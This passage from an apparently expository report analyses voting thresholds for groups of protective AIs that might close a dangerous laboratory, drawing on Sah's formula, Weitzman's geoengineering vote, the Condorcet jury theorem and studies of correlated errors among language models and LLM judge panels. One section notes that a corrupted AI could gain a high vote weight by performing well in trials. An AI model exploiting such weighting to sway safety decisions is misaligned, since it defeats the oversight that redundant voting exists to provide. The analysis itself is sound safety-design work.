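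Now suppose a missed threat would certainly destroy humanity, and the protective action is so drastic that taking it by mistake would too. The two errors are then equally bad, so β equals the odds against a threat, or 999. Unanimity is the best threshold for the five AIs, but it still protects humanity poorly. Humanity would last 1,000 cases on average without any guardians, and about 2,400 with five guardians and a unanimity rule. With a majority rule it would last only about 117, because the guardians would usually destroy humanity by mistake before the first release they were meant to stop.

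More accurate members would help far more than any choice of k. If each AI had d = 0.99 and f = 0.01, the best threshold would be four, and humanity would last about 970,000 cases on average. That figure holds only if the AIs make their mistakes independently, which nobody should assume when survival depends on it. A less dangerous action would also help, because each false alarm would do less harm.

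Irreversibility can also affect the threshold without being fatal. If the AIs can vote again tomorrow, declining to close the laboratory today may only delay the closure by a day, whereas destroying its virus samples cannot be undone. Being able to decide later lowers the cost of a miss and so raises β. But if the pathogen would be beyond containment by tomorrow, while a closed laboratory could reopen within hours, a miss is harder to undo than a false alarm, and β is lower.

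### Unknown odds and disputed costs

Nobody can measure the frequency of catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose the AIs' predecessors had investigated 1,000 scares and found no engineered release. If the true rate were one in a thousand, there would be a 37% chance of that record, and a rate of one in a million fits it even better. With equal costs, the group should require unanimity at the higher rate and never act at the lower one, where β is about a million.

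Less extreme disagreements have little effect on the threshold, because β enters Sah's formula only through its logarithm. The best threshold for the five AIs rises by one vote each time β becomes 81 times larger. If the designers overestimate both the odds against a threat and the relative cost of a false alarm tenfold, their value of K is too high by only 1.05, so they would usually require one vote too many and occasionally two. The threshold is more sensitive to β when the members are less accurate. With d = 0.7 and f = 0.3, it rises by one vote for each 5.4-fold increase in β.

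Medical research has measured how widely people differ in weighing false alarms against missed cases. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports a choice experiment on screening for bowel cancer by CT scan. The median patient would accept 4,250 additional false positives for each additional cancer found, while the median professional would accept 1,250. At least a quarter of the patients would have accepted more than 4,250. The calculation assumed that 0.2% of the people screened had cancer, so the odds against it were 499 to 1. The weighted odds are then about 0.12 for the patients and 0.40 for the professionals. If the five AIs were reading the scans, a majority rule would suit both groups, though the patients' value is only just above 1/9, below which a two-vote threshold would be better.

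These were hypothetical choices about a familiar kind of harm, and a false positive in screening usually means another test. Governments arguing over protective AIs might disagree by a factor of thousands, especially if one would suffer most of the damage from a mistaken intervention.

A designer who cannot estimate β might choose three votes because the two error rates are then equal, but that choice is right only if β lies between 1/9 and 9. Every other threshold also assumes a range for β, which negotiators can use to test a proposed rule. For example, if one case in ten is real, requiring unanimity among the five AIs makes sense only if a false alarm is at least 81 times as bad as a miss. A government that proposes unanimity but thinks a missed pandemic is worse than a needlessly closed laboratory has probably made a mistake.

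The likelihood ratios also need checking, and the highest ones are the least reliable. The figure of 59,049 for a unanimous vote comes from multiplying five separate pieces of evidence, so it could be far too high if the AIs share errors. Li and Hai show that such correlation can change which threshold has the lowest expected loss. Vote-counting errors can have a similar effect. If the tally software errs once in a thousand cases, a shutdown order under unanimity has a likelihood ratio of only about 580. With β = 999, that is too low to justify the shutdown, and the designers would do better not to connect the AIs to the laboratory's locks.

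### Members that have already allowed for the odds

In Sah's formula, d and f are fixed, but an AI's willingness to vote for closure may depend on the odds and the costs. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, studied groups in which each member does what would be best if it were deciding alone. Each member receives a noisy signal, such as the loudness of a sound that may come from a predator. The signal averages 0 without a threat and 1 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so the two ranges overlap. A member votes to act if the signal exceeds a cut-off that it sets based on the odds and the costs.

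In one of their examples, the threat is real 70% of the time and both errors are equally bad. The best cut-off for a single member is then low, with a detection rate of about 91%, a false-alarm rate of about 64% and an accuracy of about 75%. A very large group of such members that followed the majority would do worse. More than half of them would vote to act even when there is no threat, so the group would always act and be right only 70% of the time. If action required votes from 75% of the members, the group's accuracy would approach 100%. In general, the required share of votes in a large group has to lie between the members' false-alarm rate and their detection rate.

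Even when a threat is rare, a quorum below one half can work better than a supermajority. Marshall and colleagues found that this is often the case when members have adjusted their own cut-offs. Take five AIs with the same kind of signal and β = 3. If each AI votes for closure whenever the signal is above the midpoint of 0.5, then d = 0.69, f = 0.31, and the best threshold is four votes. If each AI instead uses the cut-off it would use if deciding alone, it votes for closure only when the signal is above 1.6. Then d = 0.27, f = 0.055, and the best threshold is two votes.

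The designers can also start from the threshold and work out how cautious each AI should be. Koh (2004), in *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations*, derived a condition, which depends on both k and n, for the best individual cut-off when every member uses the same one. In the example with β = 3, each of the five AIs should vote for closure at a signal above 2.1 if one vote is enough, above 0.8 if three are required, and above −0.2 if all five are required. The designers should therefore reconsider k after a software update that makes the AIs more reluctant to raise the alarm, even if the AIs can tell real releases from innocent outbreaks as well as before.

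### Quorums in medical diagnosis

Radiologists who look for breast cancer must also balance two errors, missing a cancer and recalling a healthy woman for further tests. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists working separately. The researchers knew which women had cancer. They drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and calculated what each group would have decided under different quorums, repeating the procedure 2,500 times. Each time, they used half of the mammograms to set the quorum and the other half to test it.

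On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without it. With a suitable quorum, a group of five could recall 86.1% of the women with cancer and about the same share of those without it. With a different quorum, the group could cut false recalls to 22.6% while finding about the same share of cancers as one radiologist. The improvement levelled off at around nine members. Groups also did better than their best member, and giving more weight to the more accurate radiologists helped slightly more.

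These gains are much smaller than the binomial formula predicts. If five radiologists had the average error rates and made their errors independently, a simple majority vote would find 91% of cancers and falsely recall 21% of healthy women. The actual groups found about 76% of cancers at a similar false-recall rate, probably because some mammograms mislead many radiologists at once. The radiologists also did not know that anyone would combine their readings, so the study cannot show how they would have behaved as members of a voting group.

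Researchers have also tried different thresholds with language models that decide which medical papers are relevant to a review. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* compares pairs of models, and pairs of a model and a person, on 800 records. Requiring both members to include a paper gave higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the selected papers were relevant. Accepting a paper when either member included it gave higher sensitivity, and 66 of these pairings found every relevant paper. The researchers tried many combinations of models and instructions on the same records, so luck may have produced some of the perfect scores.

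*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* describes a more conservative rule, in which the software decides on a paper only if every model gives the same answer. Across six datasets, this gave better results than a majority vote but left more papers for people to read. The models probably agreed more often on the easier papers, so part of the improvement would come from leaving the harder ones to people. A group of protective AIs that referred its split votes to people would still need a default action for the laboratory while it waited for their decision.

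### Voters who want different amounts of action

Everything so far concerns members who want the same outcome but differ over the evidence. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (2015), considers voters who want different outcomes. Its subject is solar geoengineering, the planet-cooling scheme that Bostrom and colleagues also used to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. Hotter countries may want much more cooling than cooler ones, and if nobody can easily remove the reflective particles, the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone. Weitzman called that country the dominant free driver.

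In his model, each voter has a preferred level of geoengineering, x, and suffers a loss if the actual level, y, is different. The loss is λ(y − x) if y is too high and (1 − λ)(x − y) if it is too low, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the relative weight of overdoing it. With λ = 3/4, one unit too much is three times as bad as one unit too little.

If the level y rises slightly, every voter who already has as much as they want loses λ per unit, and every voter who wants more gains 1 − λ. If a share s of the voters wants more, the increase reduces the total loss when s(1 − λ) > (1 − s)λ, which simplifies to s > λ. The level should therefore keep rising as long as more than a share λ of the voters wants it to. By Weitzman's theorem, a level minimises the total loss if and only if it is the equilibrium of a vote in which an increase requires a share λ and a decrease requires a share 1 − λ. An ordinary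 majority vote is the special case where λ is one half.

Suppose five equally populous countries want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 degrees of cooling, and λ = 3/4. Four of the five, or 80%, want more than none, so a three-quarters rule lets them raise the level to 0.2 degrees. Only 60% want more than that, so the cooling stops there. The total loss is 0.45 units, compared with 0.5 for no cooling and 1.5 if the last country imposes 0.8 degrees.

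Weitzman proposed an international assembly with votes in proportion to population. Three quarters of the votes would be needed to increase geoengineering, and one quarter would be enough to reduce it. He admitted that he had chosen λ = 3/4 "somewhat arbitrarily" and suggested that a more cautious person might prefer 4/5 and a less cautious one 2/3. He thought countries should ideally settle the number at a constitutional convention well before the threat became real, when they could not yet tell which side of a vote they would be on.

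He acknowledged that he had no strong foundation for the theorem's assumption that every voter has the same λ. That assumption would be a serious problem for protective AIs that serve different countries, because they would probably not share a single λ. He also acknowledged that he had no good answer to why a country would agree to be bound by the vote, and noted that there are very few precedents for binding international votes.

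Weitzman's three-quarters rule and Sah's formula can give very different answers for the same costs. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss and a threat is as likely as not, β is 3. Under Sah's formula, the five AIs with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1 then need three votes, and 101 such AIs would need 51. Under Weitzman's rule, five voters need four votes and 101 voters need 76. In Sah's model, each additional voter brings more evidence, so a narrow majority of a large group is convincing. In Weitzman's, voters report only their own interests, and adding more of them doesn't reduce the harm to a minority that wanted less. A three-to-two vote to close the laboratory would therefore be enough if the two dissenters had merely read the evidence differently, but not if they were speaking for people whom the closure would hurt.

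## The Condorcet jury theorem and the cost of shared errors

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns voters who choose by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists the other assumptions, which are that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1 as the group grows without limit. If the protective AIs want the same outcome and disagree only about the evidence, adding members might therefore seem to make the choice of threshold unimportant, because a large enough group would hardly ever be wrong.

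To see why it rises, take a group of 2m + 1 voters and add two more. The newcomers change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote and both of them oppose it. Sometimes they correct a wrong majority and sometimes they overturn a right one. The net change in the probability of a correct majority is

C(2m + 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1),

which is positive whenever p is above one half. For p = 0.9, the probability rises from 90% with one voter to 97.2% with three and 99.1% with five. It approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers: in a large group the share of correct votes settles close to p, which is more than half.

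Under the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right even if each voter is only slightly better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculated that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would produce a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They took this figure as evidence against the theorem's assumptions, since no real electorate is infallible.

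### Thresholds other than a majority

The same reasoning applies to any rule that requires a fixed share t of the votes. In a large group of independent members, the share voting to act settles near d when the threat is real and near f when it is not. Both error rates therefore approach zero as the group grows if t lies strictly between f and d. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the missed-threat rate by exp(−2n(d − t)²) and the false-alarm rate by exp(−2n(t − f)²), so if t is close to d, the group must be very large before misses become rare.

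For independent members with d = 0.9, the missed-threat rates are:

| Members | More than half required | Four-fifths required | All required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86% | 8.1% | 41% |
| 20 | 0.0007% | 4.3% | 88% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.08% | 99.997% |

Unanimity fails the test because it sets t to 1, and no fallible member has a detection rate above 1. For twenty members under unanimity to catch 90% of releases, each would have to catch 99.5%. A rule that requires a fixed number of votes instead produces too many false alarms as the group grows. With f = 0.1, a two-vote rule would give a group of twenty a false-alarm rate of 61%. Li and Hai proved that, even when errors are correlated, a growing group eventually approves everything under a fixed k and rejects everything under unanimity, as long as the correlation is not perfect.

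### Members that do worse than chance

Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when p is below one half, so adding AIs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Suppose a weapons programme designs a pathogen to resemble a natural virus, and each AI recognises only 40% of such releases. Under majority rule, five AIs catch 32% of them, 21 catch 17% and 101 catch about 2%.

A lower threshold can fix this if the AIs still vote for closure more often when there is a release than when there is none. With d = 0.4 and f = 0.1, a group of 100 that required 25 votes would catch more than 99.9% of the disguised releases, with false alarms in only about 0.001% of other cases. Members of a k-of-n group therefore don't have to be right more than half the time in each situation, as Condorcet required, provided that d is above f and k/n lies between them. But the designers have to set the threshold before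 anyone has seen a disguised release. If they chose a simple majority because d is 0.9 for ordinary releases, the large group would miss nearly all the disguised ones. And if the disguise were good enough to make d equal to f, no threshold could help.

Members also have to be about equally accurate for the theorem to favour larger groups. Suppose one AI is right 90% of the time and the designers add two that are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker members can outvote the better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups are more reliable.

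### Margins and weights

A threshold rule turns the vote into a yes or a no and discards the margin, although the margin shows how far anyone should trust the result. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, gave the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the probability that the majority is right is 0.938. After an eight-to-six split it is only 0.845. If both answers were equally likely at the start and the majority leads by v votes, the probability that it is right is

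1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵛ).

The total number of votes doesn't appear in the formula. Two advisers who agree provide as much evidence as fourteen who split eight to six, because six votes on each side cancel out.

Narrow margins are less common when members are more accurate, but some dissent is still normal. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of votes. Officials watching a large group of protective AIs would therefore often see it split, and it would be a mistake to treat every split as a malfunction.

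When members differ in skill, the better ones should have more influence. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that, for independent voters, the best rule is a weighted majority in which a voter with accuracy p has weight ln(p/(1 − p)). This holds when both options are equally likely and both errors are equally bad. More generally, using each member's own d and f, a vote to act adds ln(d/f) to the total, and a vote against adds ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)), which is negative. The group should act when the total is at least ln β.

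Suppose the five AIs have accuracies of 99%, 90%, 90%, 70% and 70%. Their weights are 4.6, 2.2, 2.2, 0.85 and 0.85. A simple majority is wrong 2.3% of the time, compared with 1% for the best AI alone and 0.7% for the weighted vote. In the weighted vote, the other four AIs can overrule the best one only if they all agree.

Weighting votes by skill improves accuracy modestly but concentrates a lot of power in the best AI. An attacker who controlled that AI would need just one accomplice, and a corrupted AI could gain a high weight by performing well in every trial. The weights are also hard to measure. An AI that is right 99.9% of the time should get a weight of 6.9, about 50% more than one that is right 99% of the time, but 200 trials without a mistake would be unsurprising from either. When members have similar skill, equal votes lose little accuracy and are much harder to exploit.

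### Why the votes are not independent

Independence is the least realistic of Condorcet's assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagined a government that asks economists at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. Their answers are still correlated, because they all see the same reports, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret the reports with the same theories. Even weather that gives them all a headache would make them more likely to be wrong together.

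Protective AIs that never exchanged a message would have the same problem. If someone had falsified the hospital admissions data, every AI that used the data would tend to miss the release. They would also share any errors they had learned in training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, gave three reasons why language-model agents are not independent voters: they often share training data, biases from being trained to behave as intended, and the influence of the prompt's wording. A shared blind spot is the worst case. If none of the five AIs had ever seen a release that began in a laboratory's waste system, all of them might miss one.

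This dependence remains even when we know the truth. Suppose we learn that there was a release and that the first AI missed it. The miss suggests that the evidence was misleading, which makes it more likely that the second AI missed it too. To make the votes independent, we also have to hold fixed everything that influenced more than one of them, including shared data and training. Dietrich and Spiekermann called the truth and these shared circumstances together the problem the group faces.

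This repairs the independence assumption but undermines the competence assumption. An AI that is right on average will be wrong more often than not on some problems, and on those, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, voters are right 99% of the time on the easy half of problems and 49% of the time on the difficult half, so a single voter is right 74% of the time. The majority of a very large group is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the difficult ones, so it is right only about 50% of the time.

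Shared errors can greatly weaken a majority vote even among five AIs. Suppose nine in ten releases resemble known cases and each AI detects 98% of them, while one in ten is of a new kind and each AI detects 18% of those. Each AI then catches 90% of releases on average. If the votes were independent, a majority of five would miss 0.86% of releases. With these shared errors it misses 9.6%, barely better than the 10% a single AI misses, because it misses nearly all the releases of the new kind. A majority of three would miss slightly fewer, 9.3%, and as the group grows, the share missed approaches the 10% that are new.

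Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a jury theorem that avoids these objections. It assumes that votes are independent given the problem, that all voters are equally good on each problem, and that problems tend to be easy rather than difficult, meaning that voters are right with probability ½ + x at least as often as with probability ½ − x, for every positive x. Majorities in larger groups are then more reliable, but not infallible. Their accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which voters are right half the time. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% difficult, the limit is 80%. The releases of a new kind violate the third condition, since an accuracy of 18% is more common than one of 82%, so five AIs could do worse than three.

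Under Condorcet's version of the theorem, adding voters is enough, and discussion among them is dangerous because it makes their judgements alike. If accuracy has a ceiling, as in the revised theorem, designers should instead try to turn difficult problems into easy ones, for instance by training the AIs on new kinds of release or having them share evidence. Sharing would help if only one of the five AIs had found the signs of a disguised release, but it would do harm if the evidence were false and the other four would otherwise never have seen it.

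The most direct way to make the AIs' votes independent is to give each AI separate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own test for a virus on the same patient. Five AIs could likewise order separate tests on separate samples. But their tests might all rely on the same chemistry, and the available evidence may not settle the question. If the laboratory has destroyed its records and its strains resemble natural ones, even an AI that reasons perfectly could reach the wrong answer.

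### The effective number of votes

A simple formula expresses how much information correlation removes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' votes, given whether the threat is real. If one vote has variance v, the average of n votes has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. The two are equal when m is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the effective number of votes. With ρ = 0.2, five AIs are worth 2.8 independent ones and a hundred AIs are worth 4.8. However many members join, the number stays below 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case. Reducing the correlation therefore soon becomes more valuable than adding members. Five AIs with ρ = 0.1 are worth 3.6 independent votes, more than any number of AIs with ρ = 0.3.

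The formula describes how much the share of votes varies, which doesn't fully determine how often the group is wrong. A well-known model of dependence illustrates this. Each voter copies an outside opinion leader with probability π and otherwise follows its own judgement. For protective AIs, the leader might be a widely used database that classifies viruses. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, showed that if the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is π². He also restated an existing guarantee for large groups in terms of this correlation. If voters are right 90% of the time and copy the leader less than about 44% of the time, which means a correlation below about 0.20, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

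Suppose each of the five AIs copies the database 40% of the time, so that ρ is 0.16. The effective number of votes is about three, and a majority of three independent AIs would be wrong 2.8% of the time. The actual group is wrong 4.4% of the time, mainly because the database misleads several members at once. For an unlimited group, the formula overestimates the error instead. It gives about six effective votes, but the majority would always be right, because 54% of members would still vote correctly when the database was wrong. If members copied the database 50% of the time, only 45% would vote correctly in those cases, and the unlimited group would repeat every error in the database. The effective number of votes can warn designers about redundancy, but they should not use it to calculate error rates.

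### A model of shared errors

Li and Hai used a model in which some cases are harder than others for every member. Given whether the threat is real, member i has the score

Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ.

All members share W, which can represent how misleading the case is. Each εᵢ is specific to member i. W and the εᵢ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A member that is right with probability p votes correctly when its score is at most Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. ρ is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between members' scores rather than their votes.

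In an unlimited group the members' own terms average out, and only W matters. More than half of the members are wrong when √ρ W is greater than Φ⁻¹(p). The majority's error rate therefore approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

which is above zero for any positive correlation. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. With a latent correlation of 0.6, dividing by √0.6 gives 1.65, so even an unlimited majority is wrong about 4.9% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3 the limit is about 1%, and at 0.9 it is 8.8%, close to the 10% of a single member. The value of 0.6 is realistic, since it is about the average that Li and Hai measured between language models from different families.

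Li and Hai proved that no rule based only on the votes can eliminate error in either a small or an unlimited group if the errors are correlated in both states. Changing the share of votes required reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With independent votes, a four-fifths rule for members with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would eliminate both kinds in a large enough group. With a latent correlation of 0.6, an unlimited group under the same rule would still miss 17% of releases and raise false alarms in 1% of the other cases.

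For the five AIs in the laboratory case, with the same d and f, the model gives these rates:

| Votes needed (k) | False alarms, independent | False alarms, latent correlation 0.6 | Missed threats, independent | Missed threats, latent correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 27% | 0.001% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 13% | 0.046% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 6.5% | 0.86% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 3.0% | 8.1% | 13% |
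| 5 | 0.001% | 1.1% | 41% | 27% |

Correlation most increases the type of error that each extreme rule is meant to prevent. Under unanimity, false alarms become about a thousand times more common, because a case that misleads one AI often misleads all five. The same happens to missed threats when any member can act alone. Correlation also reduces the type of error that each extreme rule is most prone to. Under unanimity, for example, the group misses fewer releases, because members that detect the same releases are less likely to block each other. As the correlation approaches 1, all five rules approach the performance of a single AI, with a 10% rate for each type of error.

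Shared errors also make the votes much weaker evidence than they seem. A latent correlation of 0.6 between the AIs reduces the likelihood ratios for three, four and five votes from 9, 729 and 59,049 to about 1.8, 7 and 70. If one case in a thousand is a real release, a unanimous vote raises the probability of a release to 6.5%, compared with 98% for independent AIs.

Correlation between the AIs moves the best threshold away from a majority in both directions. With β = 5, the threshold rises from three votes for independent AIs to four for correlated ones. With β = 20, it rises from four to five, and with β = 0.2, where misses are the greater worry, it falls from three to two. If β is above 70, the correlated group should not have the power to close the laboratory at all, although five independent AIs could justify a shutdown at values almost a thousand times higher. A designer who assumes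 independence will tend to choose a threshold too close to the middle, and will sometimes let a group close the laboratory when even a unanimous vote would not justify it.

### Common-cause failures

Engineers use a simpler model of shared failures, called the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause disables every component at once, such as a flood or a maintenance error. Engineers write the shared fraction as β, but this report uses b to avoid confusion with the weighted odds.

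If sensors develop hidden faults at rate λ and technicians test them at intervals of τ, a common cause adds about bλτ/2 to the probability of a failure on demand under every voting rule. The faults that remain independent occur at rate (1 − b)λ. A one-of-two system therefore fails with an average probability of about

((1 − b)λτ)²/3 + bλτ/2,

and a two-of-three system with ((1 − b)λτ)² + bλτ/2. For the sensors in the earlier example, with λ = 0.02 and τ = 1, the results are:

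| Voting rule | No common cause | b = 5% | b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One-of-two | 0.013% | 0.062% | 0.11% |
| Two-of-three | 0.04% | 0.086% | 0.13% |

At b = 10%, no number of sensors can bring the probability below 0.1%. The choice of voting rule also matters less. Without common causes, the two-of-three system fails three times as often as the one-of-two system, but at b = 10% it fails only about 20% more often. More frequent tests help less too. Halving the interval between tests cuts the two-of-three system's failures to a quarter without common causes, but only to 44% at b = 10%. Engineers get more from reducing b, for example by combining sensors that work on different physical principles.

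In the beta-factor model, if a tenth of each AI's misses have a shared cause, all five AIs miss the same 1% of releases, so the group misses at least 1% even when a single vote is enough to close the laboratory. Li and Hai's model gives almost the same figure for the single-vote rule with a correlation of 0.6, but its missed-threat rate under majority rule is 6.5%, compared with 1.6% in the beta-factor model. The beta-factor model leaves out causes that mislead only three or four of the five members, so it suits a failed power supply or a corrupted data feed better than a pathogen that is hard to recognise. Designers therefore could not work out how a majority rule would perform by counting only the cases in which every AI failed.

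A common cause can make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a split one. Suppose that in 1% of cases, whether or not there is a release, a faulty sequencing result makes all five AIs vote for closure, and that otherwise they vote independently with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Among cases without a release, almost every unanimous vote for closure then comes from the fault. A unanimous vote therefore multiplies the odds of a release by only 59, while a four-to-one vote for closure multiplies them by 729, because a dissenting vote rules out the fault. With β = 100, the group should close the laboratory when exactly four AIs vote for it but not when all five do.

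Li and Hai found the same reversal in their model when errors are more strongly correlated in cases where the group should not act than in cases where it should. In one example with nine members, unanimous approval is weaker evidence for acting than approval by eight. If errors are equally correlated whether or not the group should act, the reversal cannot occur in their model, and each additional vote strengthens the evidence for acting.

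A k-of-n rule that triggers a shutdown at four votes must also trigger one at five. The designers could instead have someone check the sequencing result whenever all five AIs vote for a shutdown. But all five would also vote for one in 59% of real releases, so the check would delay more than half of the needed shutdowns.

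## How often AI systems make the same mistakes

The more often AI systems make the same mistakes, the less protection a vote among them provides. Researchers have measured how often today's language models get the same cases wrong, and engineers have older evidence of shared errors from independently written programs and duplicated sensors.

### Twenty-eight models on four tasks

The 28 language models in Li and Hai's experiment checked programs, factual claims, worked solutions to maths problems, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model had to reply "approve" or "reject". Li and Hai made some of the bad cases themselves, for instance by changing one number in a correct solution. Twenty of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and belonged to ten families of related models. The other eight came from eight different companies,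 including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each model voted on every case four times, three of them with some randomness in its choice of words. These three votes were nearly identical, with a median latent correlation of 1.00 and an average of 0.84. Taking the majority of three votes from the same model reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Five copies of one AI would therefore protect the laboratory's neighbours little better than a single copy.

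Models from different open-weight families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on cases they should have approved and 0.60 on cases they should have rejected. Most pairs were between 0.24 and 0.85. The correlation between the votes themselves is lower. If each AI is right 90% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 means a correlation of about 0.32 between votes, so five AIs are worth about 2.2 independent ones.

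Li and Hai also tested whether knowing the correlations helps to choose a threshold. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations from half of the cases, chose thresholds for groups of three to nine members, and measured the losses on the other half. The weighted odds β ranged from 1/4 to 4. On a scale where a group that rejects everything scores 100, majority rule had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold from β and the error rates, but assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Including the correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. The total reduction was 15.7%, and more than four fifths of it came from using β and the error rates. In groups of copies of one model, the total reduction was only 2%, because nearly identical votes lead to the same decision at almost any threshold.

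The small gain from including correlations may understate their importance for protective AIs. The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of comparisons, but when β is between 1/4 and 4, a threshold that is one vote off often performs almost as well. When threats are rare, β can reach the hundreds, and wrongly assuming independence can then worsen performance far more.

Increasing the group from three members to 25 cut the average loss by between 10% and 21% on three of the tasks, but raised it slightly on the maths task, probably because many of the smaller models did little better than guessing.

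### Nine judges from seven developers

Developers often use a panel of language models to judge the output of other models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

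The errors in the judges' votes had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. This agrees well with Li and Hai's results, because a latent correlation of 0.6 between members this accurate gives a correlation of about 0.40 between their votes. Kohli repeated the test on sentences from another collection, questions about which of two explanations is more plausible, and pairs of AI responses in which one was better.

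| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best judge | Predicted accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better AI response | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel roughly matched its best member on the first task and did worse on the other three. That comparison is a little harsh, because nobody can identify the best judge without knowing the right answers. On the first task, the panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average judge, who was right 67.5% of the time. Kohli also cites earlier research in which panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed a single large one on six datasets. Nobody could check in advance how accurate protective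 AIs would be in a real catastrophe, so doing better than a randomly chosen member is a significant benefit.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Methods that gave stable results, such as weighting judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Removing a judge often worked better. Six of the nine removals improved the panel's accuracy on the first task, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other judges, added 1.3 points.

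All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions in the first task, and they were right on 90.9% of these, compared with 63.1% of the rest. If the judges had made errors independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%. Suppose a group of protective AIs were also right in 90.9% of their unanimous verdicts on a test where half the cases were real threats. A unanimous vote for action would then multiply the odds of a threat by about 10. If only one case in a thousand is a real threat, such a vote raises the probability from 0.1% to about 1%.

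Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli checked this on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the people had agreed, and the effective number of votes was still only 2.67. Ten people drawn at random from the same crowd would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the task. Human specialists who had trained together might be more alike than people drawn at random.

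### Agreement on wrong answers

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. In a set of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. In a set of 349 models, with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

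More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the set of 71, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average picked the same wrong option about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. This suggests that progress alone is unlikely to make errors independent.

These percentages do not show how often a shutdown vote would fail, because Kim and colleagues' measure leaves out how often members are wrong together. The vote depends on that frequency because, when the only possible answers are yes and no, any two members that are both wrong give the same answer, as McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) pointed out in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*.

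Their measure is more useful for assessing a possible remedy. Designers could require each AI to name the strain it thinks the laboratory released and how it escaped, and count votes together only if these details match. If there are many possible answers and errors are independent, two AIs would rarely give the same wrong answer, and McAllister and colleagues note that two matching answers can then be enough. The 42% figure suggests that, with current models, requiring matching answers would expose 58% of the cases in which two models are both wrong, rather than the 87% expected from guessing.

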